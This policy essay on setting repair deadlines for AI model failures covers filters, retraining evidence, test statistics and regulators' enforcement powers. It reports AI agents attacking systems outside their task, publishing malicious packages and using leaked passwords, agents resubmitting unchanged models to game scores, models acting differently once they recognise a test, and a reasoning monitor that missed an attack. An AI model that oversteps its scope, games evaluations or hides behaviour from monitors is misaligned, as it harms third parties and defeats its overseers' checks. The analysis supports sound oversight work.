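Changing a model's instructions is just as quick, but instructions can lose their effect during a long task. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 attack and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% of the time with one turn in between, and 40% with three. The original attack took almost 1,900 actions, so a single instruction at the start would probably have done very little.

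A filter is usually a second model that checks what the main model is asked to do, or is about to do, and blocks anything dangerous. Anthropic found that the cyber filters it ships with another model would have blocked all three attacks it studied in depth, and that the filter in its coding product would have blocked two. A different monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A regulator should ask what a filter checks, and be wary of one that depends on the model's own explanation.

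Filters also have drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that, in tests, Anthropic's filters cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the model cost about 24% more to run. That seems worthwhile for blocking weapons instructions but perhaps not for fixing a minor failure. No single safeguard catches everything, so developers combine several. OpenAI, for example, uses trained refusals, filters and later detection against cyber abuse.

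Retraining is the only one of the six that changes what the model tends to do, but it can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In the system card released with Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less flattery than in the previous version but slightly more replies that discourage or lecture the user. The new model was also a little easier to misdirect with harmful standing instructions. A regulator that checked only the listed failure would have missed these small regressions.

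### How far retraining can get in a few days

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that retraining can meet a deadline. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten failures in small, freely available models. The failures included deception, jailbreaks, flattery, invented facts and obedience to instructions planted in a document.

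Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the research, propose a training method and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator then scored the result on three to five public tests. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed share = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that behaves well in 60% of cases before training and 94% after has closed 85% of the gap to behaving well in every case. Anthropic reports 85% for deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers' ideas, although the humans could not revise theirs after seeing results. The evaluator combined the test scores using a geometric mean, so a method scores zero if it fails to improve on even one test.

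Chen and colleagues took several precautions against repairs that only work on the tests. They hid one test for each failure from the agents, and the top method improved results on the hidden test for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than the untrained models in almost all of the automated audits, in which a simulated user pressures the model for up to five turns. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, whatever its safety score.

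They also tried something closer to a commercial repair. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained with the best method scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training.

On this evidence, 60 days to retrain a model against a well-understood failure does not look unreasonable. But a regulator should not treat a failure as fixed because retraining closed 85% of the gap. The model in the example above still misbehaves in 6% of cases, which is far too often for an agent with access to other people's systems. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models routinely undergo. They also checked for side effects in only three areas.

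When the agents trained against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so a regulator's order that names one test will probably produce a repair that suits only that test. The method also requires good tests that already exist. Anthropic's checks before release missed the problem because it had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. After a new kind of failure, the developer may need the first few weeks to build a way of measuring it.

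*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns more generally that when AI agents do the repair, humans and agents may both miss systematic errors and become confident in a repair that has not worked. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing failures with existing tests, but someone still has to judge whether those tests measure the right thing.

### How many clean runs are enough

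Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each attempt at a certain kind of task, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with Bodkin and colleagues' random audits. If *p* is 1%, the chance of 299 clean runs is just under 5%, so a tester who sees 299 clean runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

For any other rate *p*, the number of clean runs needed, *n*, satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for a small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs, and below 0.01% takes almost 30,000.

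The regulator has to choose the rate, and should base it on how often people use the model and how bad one failure would be. If customers gave an agent a million forms a day, a 0.1% failure rate would still mean 1,000 failures daily.

A strict test will also reject some good models. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 runs is ten times better than a 1% limit requires, yet it has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. The regulator could allow one failure and lengthen the test to 473 runs, which gives the same confidence.

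Unlimited retests could let a faulty model pass by luck. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test, and a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 tries. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. A company facing a deadline would be similarly tempted, so the regulator should count every attempt or require evidence of a real change before a retest.

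Testers can sometimes avoid needing very large numbers of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers much more often. Researchers sample the unsafe version's answers and weight each one by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give that answer, the original's rate is about one in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of that size from 500 samples, while plain counting would have needed 10 to 20 times as many. But the method estimates the risk for one prompt at a time, and it requires access to the model's internals, which a regulator would not get through a subscription.

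### Failures that come back in another setting

This arithmetic assumes that the test tasks resemble the tasks the model will be given later. If a model completes 299 short English forms without failing, we still don't know whether it will fail on long Portuguese ones. This problem is familiar in statistics, but it is worse for AI because retraining can remove a failure from ordinary situations and leave it in unusual ones.

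Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that a repair can seem to work on standard questions while the failure persists on others. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which is known to make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. They then tried to repair the model with 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Bad answers almost disappeared on the standard questions. When the researchers asked for answers as Python code, which resembled the original training, bad answers were about ten times as common, though still only 0.41% of the total.

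The problem was harder to detect in models trained on a mix of good and bad examples. When insecure code made up 20% of its training data, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of the ordinary questions but to 22.3% of the same questions asked in the coding format. A tester who knew only the ordinary questions would have had little reason to keep the entry open.

Dubiński and colleagues also examined inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used to train its own models. The developer adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look like something the user wanted, so the model is less likely to make it a general habit. Here too the behaviour could return when a later instruction resembled the one from training, and sometimes when the later instruction meant the opposite. Some models that had learned to play Hitler under such an instruction again claimed to be Hitler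 when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

The researchers created these failures on purpose and describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. The repairs were also useful, since they generally made bad behaviour rarer even in the settings that brought it back. But the experiments are evidence against declaring a failure fixed when the model has been tested only with ordinary questions.

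A tester might be able to find the bad settings more systematically. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive a suppressed behaviour most strongly when they produce internal activity similar to that of the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did. If the result holds for commercial models, an auditor with access to a model's internal activity could identify the prompts most likely to revive a repaired failure and test those first.

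### When the model can tell it is a test

A model may also behave well because it has recognised the test. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from the user or secretly breaking a rule (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). They taught the models principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

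That is a thirtyfold improvement, and with a limit of 1%, the regulator might have closed the entry. But after the training, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed such thoughts and rarer when they added them. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) presents this as direct evidence that test awareness changes safety scores. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests, and the researchers could not say how much.

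Newer models are better at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

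The study measured what models can do when asked directly, so it does not show that they wonder unprompted whether they are being tested, or that they act on the answer. Other evidence suggests that they often do wonder. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced this suspicion in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 has significant awareness of tests and does not always put it into words. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra voices much more of this awareness than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research considered its own tests of Astra less informative for that reason.

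A model can also pass its developer's own closure test and do badly in outside testing, as Astra did. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. But in simulated exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber filters off carried out an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported.

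The failure is gone on OpenAI's test but has become more than four times as common on the institute's. Both results could be accurate, because the tests used different tasks and perhaps different versions of the model. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 attack, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The test cannot show whether they would have stopped on the real internet or, like Mythos 5, called it a simulation and carried on.

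Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish each safety test's result with a measure of how recognisable the test is. A regulator could also collect evidence from real use. Suppose Anthropic blocks Haiku from submitting forms and records each time the model tries to submit one after a user has told it to stop. Every recorded attempt is a failure in a real task. If customers give Haiku 3,000 such tasks and it makes no attempt, that is good evidence that its failure rate in real use is below 0.1%. The records can therefore measure the repair while the block prevents harm, but they count only failures that the developer already knows how to recognise.

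### Whether software's rules fit AI

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, in *Position*, see problems beyond testing and argue that any attempt to adapt the existing rules for reporting software flaws to AI security is "doomed to fail". Most software flaws are well-defined bugs that a programmer can fix, but the weaknesses of AI models are mostly known already, affect nearly every model, and show up query by query. There can be dozens or hundreds of ways to produce the same bad result. Defences for large models are immature, and it may be impossible to prove what caused a particular failure.

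Their objection matters for deadlines because a disclosure deadline like Project Zero's 90 days assumes that the vendor can produce a fix in that time, and an AI developer may be unable to produce one at all.

This argument is sound against copying the software rules unchanged, but weaker against deadlines in general, because a regulator can set one date for containment and a later one for the lasting repair, as in the draft entry for Haiku. A developer can contain a failure without knowing its cause. Bieringer and colleagues similarly propose that organisations share harmful inputs in batches, partly to give providers time to change who can access a system and to add conventional security measures.

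They are also writing about attacks, in which an opponent keeps looking for an input the defence missed. Most of the recorded failures of 2026 involved no opponent. Nobody was trying to make Haiku submit a form, so a repair that works on 99.9% of ordinary forms would be useful, whereas an attacker would look for the other 0.1%. For jailbreaks the pessimism seems justified, and a regulator might have to accept permanent containment with regular retesting.

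A defender of Bieringer and colleagues could answer that containment puts too little pressure on developers. A company might put up a filter in two days and then ask for one extension after another. Unlike a restriction on a popular feature, an invisible filter gives the company no reason to finish the repair, so the regulator would need some other penalty for missing the repair date.

### A two-stage deadline for the Mythos 5 attack

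The attack by Mythos 5 is a hard case for any repair deadline, because Anthropic's tests before release missed the problem and its investigation found no root cause. During a hacking exercise, the model reached the real internet and published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used a leaked password to enter a security company's database. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July 2026. In the table's hypothetical example, a regulator lists the failure that same day as "the model attacks systems outside its assigned task". The dates and limits are illustrative.

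| Date | What Anthropic must do | How outsiders check | If Anthropic misses the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August (day 3) | Cut live internet access from its tests of Mythos 5 and turn on tools that block attacks | Testers try to reach the internet from each test environment and replay the recorded attack against the blocking tools | All hacking tests of the model stop |
| 29 August (day 30) | Search old logs for similar attacks and report how often the failure occurs | Testers examine a sample of the logs and write new scenarios, which they keep secret | The restriction extends to Anthropic's other advanced models |
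| 28 September (day 60) | Show a failure rate below 1% | 299 clean runs on the secret scenarios, with a measure of how easily the model recognises them as tests | The restriction stays, and Anthropic gets a new date only if it shows progress |

Anthropic could have met the first date, since disconnecting a test from the internet requires no research. If the regulator had applied the restriction to all of Anthropic's internal tests, not only those of Mythos 5, it would probably have prevented most of the 19 visa applications that another model submitted in August.

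The log search was feasible too. Anthropic found its fourth attack in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

Anthropic would almost certainly have missed the last deadline. Even its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time in the simulated version of the attack. At that rate, a 299-run test would produce around 90 failures. The regulator would keep the restriction and set a new deadline, because a fall from 80% to 30% is real progress. CISA's tiers similarly allow an agency more time to fix a flaw on a machine that outsiders cannot reach.

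Testing also takes time. The original runs each lasted 10 to 34 hours. With 100 copies of the model running at once, 299 runs would take up to about four days. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take up to six weeks, which is most of the 60 days. Testers could save time by starting each run just before the dangerous decision, as Anthropic did in some of its experiments. But the model would begin with a history of bad behaviour that it had not produced in that run, which could make it behave worse than it would in a full task.

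If Anthropic stops using Mythos 5 before the final date, the regulator could close the entry for that model, but it should open one for Mythos 5.1, which showed the same failure less often. Otherwise a developer could clear all its entries every few months by releasing new versions.

If a later model passed, the regulator could restore internet access in steps, beginning with tasks where the blocking tools stay on and count any attempt to leave the assigned target. The regulator would treat the failure as closed only for the version that passed. Any substantial retraining could bring the failure back, so before releasing the next version, the developer should have to repeat the test with new scenarios written by people outside the company.

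## What power does a regulator have over a private AI developer?

A repair schedule like the one for Mythos 5 means little unless Anthropic has to follow it. CISA can give a federal agency three days to fix a software flaw, but no US regulator has similar authority over a frontier AI developer. Anyone who wants a repair by a certain date needs another way to penalize delay.

### Why CISA's directives stop at federal agencies

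CISA's authority comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). The act requires agencies to comply with directives that protect federal information and systems, though it exempts national security systems and some military and intelligence ones. The White House budget office can revise or repeal a directive that conflicts with its policies.

These directives work without fines because CISA and the agencies it directs answer to the same president, and the same budget office reviews their spending. An agency that finds a deadline impossible raises the problem inside the government. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, agencies that would have "severe difficulty" installing a particular patch are supposed to contact CISA.

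A company has its own owners and money, and it can challenge government orders in court. Even a president needs legal authority to give it orders. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 stayed well within that limit. It asked developers to share their most powerful new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. Homeland Security News Wire's *Not Regulation. Not Even Oversight. Trump’s AI Order Won’t Be Enough* points out that sharing is voluntary and that the order places no obligations on developers, however dangerous their models. The order also doesn't state that officials will assess the models during those 30 days.

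A government can bind a developer only through legislation, a contract or the company's own consent. Companies consented to the White House Accord and the FTC's consent orders. The government can use contracts to require its suppliers to meet CISA's deadlines. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that lies about meeting such terms can owe three times the government's losses.

Legislation reaches the most companies, but a developer can still challenge a regulator's orders in court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, could not impose fines for fraud without a jury trial. A new AI regulator might also have to sue to impose fines, which would add months or years.

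### The price of a fine

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and the European Commission can fine one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The two are easier to compare as the time a developer needs to earn the money:

hours of revenue = fine ÷ annual revenue × 8,760

The table applies this formula to two imaginary developers. The larger one earns slightly more than Facebook did in the year before its $5 billion privacy penalty. Anthropic has filed for a public offering, which requires audited accounts. Once those accounts are public, anyone can apply the formula to its revenue.

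| Maximum penalty | Developer with revenue of $1 billion a year | Developer with revenue of $60 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an FTC order: about $53,000 per violation | 28 minutes | 28 seconds |
| California's SB 53: $1 million per violation | 9 hours | 9 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act: $3 million for a later violation | 26 hours | 26 minutes |
| EU AI Act: 3% of turnover | 263 hours ($30 million) | 263 hours ($1.8 billion) |

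The EU's maximum fine is about 11 days of a developer's revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum becomes a smaller share of revenue as a developer grows. A court would have to find 1,800 separate violations before the larger developer owed California as much as it could owe the EU.

A fine also has to cost more than the repair. Suppose a regulator orders the larger developer to switch off one feature for 60 days, and the developer loses 1% of its revenue over that period. Compliance costs it about $99 million, or 99 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Any restriction that costs this developer more than 0.01% of its revenue over 60 days is more expensive than that fine. With the EU's maximum fine, ignoring the order has a higher expected cost than complying if the chance of paying the full fine is above 5.5%.

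California's law does not punish a missed repair. The maximum fine is $1.8 billion, but the Commission would be unlikely to impose that much for a failure that did little harm.

A penalty that grows daily would suit repair deadlines better, because the developer would have a reason to comply for as long as the delay lasted. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission can charge a large platform up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply with certain decisions. For the larger developer in the table, the maximum would be about $8 million a day, five times what it would lose by switching off the feature.

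### Bans, contracts and bad publicity

A regulator can influence a developer much faster by shutting it out of a market than by fining it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 because it was including personal data in its answers without a legal basis. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access within a month, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

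The ban got quick results but not a full repair. OpenAI told the authority that it could not yet correct false statements about people, and offered to delete them instead. The authority let the service return on those terms. A regulator that bans a popular product also comes under pressure, and may accept containment because it is available soon.

Suspending a company's permit can affect it far more than a fine. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) includes the driverless-taxi company Cruise among its examples of the losses companies have suffered after serious incidents. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks later. Cruise later admitted that its report to federal regulators had left out the dragging, and paid $500,000. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the taxi business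 in 2024. The $500,000 would hardly have changed Cruise's plans, but without the permits it could not run driverless taxis in its home state.

Government contracts give officials less influence over the largest developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The full $200 million is 29 hours of revenue for the larger developer in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered federal agencies their chat products for $1 that year, so threatening to cancel those deals will not speed up repairs. Contracts are still useful because an agency can add a repair deadline when it next buys or renews, without a new law.

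Publicity is quick and needs no legal power, but its effects are hard to confine to the company at fault. Dave and colleagues cite an estimate that Volkswagen's emissions scandal cost other German carmakers the equivalent of 23.5% of their annual US sales, even after counting the customers they gained from Volkswagen. One AI developer's failure could similarly hurt competitors that did nothing wrong. A public list of failures would at least let customers see which developer had the problem and whether that developer had fixed it.

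Liability claims usually take years and depend on measurable harm. Insurance could work sooner, because an insurer can refuse to renew a policy until the customer fixes a known fault. Insurers have done this with steam boilers since the 1860s, sending their own inspectors. But AI insurers have few losses on which to base a price, unlike boiler insurers, who had many explosions to learn from. A rich developer can also go without insurance unless a law requires it.

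Securities law becomes more important once a developer sells shares to the public. A company may mislead investors if it describes a problem as possible when it knows the problem has already happened. In 2018 Google found a bug that had exposed users' data, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. A developer with a serious unrepaired failure would have to be careful about what it tells investors in its share offering.

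However, the law covers only facts that matter to investors, and 20 incomplete visa applications probably don't. A US rule from 2023 also requires listed companies to disclose important cyber incidents within four business days of deciding that they are important. The rule covers attacks that endanger the company's own systems or data, so it probably wouldn't apply to an agent that breaks into someone else's.

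| Lever | Who can use it | How fast it works | What the developer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | A regulator or attorney general with a statute behind it | Months to years | Minutes to days of revenue |
| Market access | A regulator with power over the product | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | All sales of the product in that market |
| Government contracts | Any agency that buys from the developer | At the next purchase or renewal | A small share of revenue for the largest developers |
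| Publicity | Anyone who knows the facts | A day | Customers, staff and investors, though rivals may suffer too |
| Liability | Injured people and state attorneys general | Years | Damages roughly in line with the harm |
| Insurance | Insurers, or legislators if they make cover compulsory | At the yearly renewal | Higher premiums or no cover |
| Securities disclosure | Shareholders and the SEC | Days to disclose, years to litigate | A lower share price and the cost of a settlement |

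A regulator could probably best enforce a repair date with the power to restrict one feature, backed by a daily fine if the developer refuses to comply. It would then not have to threaten a complete ban that it may be unwilling to carry out.

### A simulated regulator

That judgement rests on experience with other industries, because nobody seems to have compared these levers on real AI developers. Dave and colleagues have built a simulation in which six AI companies compete for customers and investment over 40 simulated months. Language models play the companies, the investors and the regulator. The regulator can ask for voluntary commitments, publish a warning, require disclosure, order an audit or impose a sanction.

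The simulation does not show which of these works best. Dave and colleagues were instead studying whether AI testers should keep their test questions secret, and they chose the effects of the regulator's actions themselves. An audit reduces a company's research efficiency by 15% for three months, and a sanction reduces the company's chance of an incident by a quarter while the sanction lasts. Using the model to test whether sanctions prevent incidents would therefore mostly reproduce the number they had put in.

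The paper also reports runs of the simulation without the regulator. The effect on how far one company dominated the market was small or changed direction between runs, and the paper draws no conclusion from it. This is weak evidence that regulation is useless, because the audits were only advisory and the simulated companies' prompts did not include the regulator's actions. A company learned of a sanction only through its effects, so the threat of one could not deter it.

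In one run that Dave and colleagues describe, a critical incident reduced the leading company's market share by 36 percentage points in a single month, and the regulator ordered an audit five months later. Customers plausibly react before regulators do, but this was one run, and the model also assumed that customers dislike incidents.

In its current form, the simulation could not test repair deadlines, because its incidents are random events, not symptoms of a fault that persists until somebody fixes it. Dave and colleagues suggest a future study in which a company promises to spend a certain amount on safety, and the regulator later checks and punishes a broken promise. That would come closer to testing deadlines, though the punishment's effect would still depend on the modellers' assumptions.

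### Whether one failure can justify a heavy penalty

Regulators might hesitate to use strong powers even if they had them. Reed and colleagues studied UK and EU rules on data protection, financial services, online platforms and AI. They argue that regulators struggle to justify severe penalties for isolated AI failures, and that this weakens the duty.

Some of these rules look strict. Data protection law requires a company to achieve certain results, and in theory it doesn't matter why the company failed. Regulators have also rejected the excuse that a machine made the decision. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that wrongly marked people from minorities as likely fraudsters, and the Dutch data protection authority rejected its defence that no human had decided to discriminate.

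According to Reed and colleagues, the strict duty becomes weaker in practice. Regulators publish guidance, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that a company that followed it need only correct the failure going forward. In this guidance, regulators mostly tell companies to set up good governance, which means looking for risks, adding safeguards, monitoring the results and correcting what goes wrong. Even excellent governance only makes failures rarer, so a regulator that finds one bad failure at a well-run company has trouble arguing for a heavy fine. The duty to achieve a result becomes a duty of "due diligence", which Reed and colleagues consider somewhat stricter than reasonable care but much weaker than an absolute obligation.

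The UK data protection regulator's policy, which they quote, fits this account. The regulator promises to act more strongly as problems become more frequent or severe, and to treat companies that report themselves more leniently. In serious cases, it can still use its strongest powers immediately.

The argument is persuasive for the companies it mainly concerns, such as a bank that buys an AI agent and cannot see how the developer trained it. (Microsoft, which sells AI services to such companies, funded the research.) The argument is weaker for a frontier developer. Reed and colleagues say accountability requires both knowledge and control, which are usually split between several companies in the AI supply chain, but Anthropic has nearly all of both when it runs its own model in its own test.

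A list of known failures makes it harder for a developer to call a failure isolated. Once a regulator has listed Haiku's tendency to submit forms too early and given Anthropic a deadline to block it, Anthropic knows about the problem and controls whether it is blocked in time. A penalty for missing the deadline would punish Anthropic for its own delay rather than for unpredictable behavior by its model.

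Reed and colleagues note that most of the duties the EU's AI Act places on companies that use high-risk systems are duties of care, but that the duty to suspend a system when there is reason to think it poses a risk is absolute. Legislators could make the containment deadline for a listed failure equally strict and judge the slower work of retraining by whether the developer made a serious effort.

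Reed and colleagues also doubt that a single breach by an AI agent is much help in predicting whether the same service, or a similar one, will commit another. If they are right, many entries on a list of known failures would be useless. Their doubt seems too strong for the best-studied failures of 2026, since Mythos 5 usually misbehaved again when Anthropic recreated the circumstances of its attack. But it is a good reason to measure how often a failure recurs before demanding an expensive repair.

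### Small regulators and large developers

Regulators have far fewer people than the companies they supervise. Financial Express reports that the EU's AI Office added 38 staff in the summer of 2026 to monitor companies from start-ups to OpenAI and DeepSeek. If all 38 read one transcript a minute, eight hours a day for 220 days a year, they would need 120 years to read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched.

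Anthropic did not read them all by hand either. A regulator need not repeat the whole search if the developer has to prove that its repair works, as in the schedule for Mythos 5. That requirement makes the developer's superior knowledge less of an advantage.

The Commission has launched a tool that lets technology workers report suspected breaches confidentially, according to Financial Express. An engineer who knows that a developer never made a repair it claimed to have made could tell the Commission which logs to request.

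Developers could pay for the regulator's staff. A yearly fee of 0.05% of revenue would raise $30 million from a company with revenue of $60 billion, enough for 120 people at $250,000 each. The fee should be based on revenue because a fast-growing developer may report no profit. It should also go into a common fund, so that no company can threaten to stop paying its own inspectors.

### Governments that need the models

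A government may not want to restrict a model that its own staff use. Homeland Security News Wire's article argues that the main purpose of the June order was to give US agencies early access to new models so they could prepare their defences and, presumably, use the models against adversaries. Officials who depend on a developer's goodwill for early access have a reason to avoid antagonising it.

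The private economy may become just as dependent. Reed and colleagues warn that important functions in finance increasingly rely on a few cloud and model providers. They expect the UK to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would bring them partly under financial regulation. A regulator could then set requirements for a developer because banks rely on it, even if the developer is not a financial company.

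A regulator can sometimes enforce rules against a company its government depends on. The US government buys military aircraft from Boeing, but its aviation regulator still grounded the 737 MAX, though only after China and the EU had done so. A government can make enforcement easier by keeping a second supplier ready and by restricting one feature at a time. It should also keep the officials who buy AI separate from those who enforce repair deadlines.

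### Conflict between Washington and the states

States have passed most US law on frontier AI, and the federal government has tried to stop them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress has to override the law, or a court has to find that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers must house pigs, even though the rules affected farmers in other states, which gives the states a fairly good precedent. Congress has not overridden the two main state AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

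Developers have a reasonable complaint about states setting different repair deadlines. If New York allowed 30 days to correct a failure and California allowed 60, a developer would have to meet New York's deadline everywhere unless it ran a separate version for New Yorkers. A single federal list with one set of deadlines would avoid this. But if Congress overrides the state laws before creating such a list, developers could have fewer duties than they have now. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state reporting rules but, as described so far, would not require repairs.

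### Developers abroad

A regulator has less power over a company with no staff or assets in its country, and daily fines don't help if the company doesn't pay them. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet for its search engine. Reed and colleagues report that the French, UK, Italian and Greek authorities held Clearview responsible, even though software had collected the photographs. France fined it €20 million in October 2022 and threatened another €100,000 for each day it kept breaking the order. Six months later, Clearview had sent no proof of compliance, and France charged it another €5.2 million.

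Clearview had little business in Europe to lose, but the leading developers sell there, so they have more reason to cooperate. The AI Act generally requires a foreign provider of a general-purpose model to appoint a representative in the EU. A regulator can also act through companies in its jurisdiction, for example by ordering an app store to remove a product or a cloud service to stop offering a model.

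American companies are foreign developers to most of the world. In the Medicare case, Australia could take its own portal offline but had no ready way to make OpenAI repair the agent. A shared list would help smaller countries, because a developer that might ignore one of them would find it costly to lose access to a dozen at once.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version but cannot make people install it. Users can also remove the repair. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) describes undoing the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

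CISA's catalog of software flaws suits open-weight models well, because each organisation has to update its own copy, as with other software. An entry could name the faulty version, link to the repaired one, and set a date by which hospitals, banks and government agencies must switch. Regulators could also ask the few large sites that host such models to stop offering the old version.

These steps would help with accidents, because most businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, but they would do little to stop a criminal who wants the faulty version. If a model could seriously help someone build a weapon, the only reliable time to act is before the developer releases the weights, so the regulator would need the power to test the model and delay its release. The June order disclaims any such power.

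### Failures inside the laboratory

Product recalls also don't cover internal agents, such as those in the Medicare and visa cases. Reed and colleagues describe a similar gap in UK law. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could examine whether the social network X protected its users from illegal AI-generated images, but it had no power to investigate how the separate Grok service created them.

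Legislators can close this gap by regulating the dangerous activity itself. American laboratories must register with the government before they work with certain dangerous germs and toxins, even if they sell nothing, and the government can inspect them. In July 2019 federal officials suspended this work at the Army's main infectious-disease laboratory, partly because of problems with how it decontaminated waste water. After the laboratory made changes, officials let it resume some of the work that November and all of it the following spring.

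A similar law for AI could require a developer to register any test that gives an advanced agent access to the live internet. The developer would name the person responsible, the limits on the agent, and the logs it would keep. If an agent broke those limits, the regulator could suspend that kind of test until the developer showed that its repair worked.

The regulator could register types of test, since developers would object that they run too many tests to wait for approval of each one. It could exempt tests with no connection to outside systems. It would also have to decide which models count as advanced. A rule based on which systems the agent can access would work better than the AI Act's threshold for training computation, which might miss a small model like Haiku.
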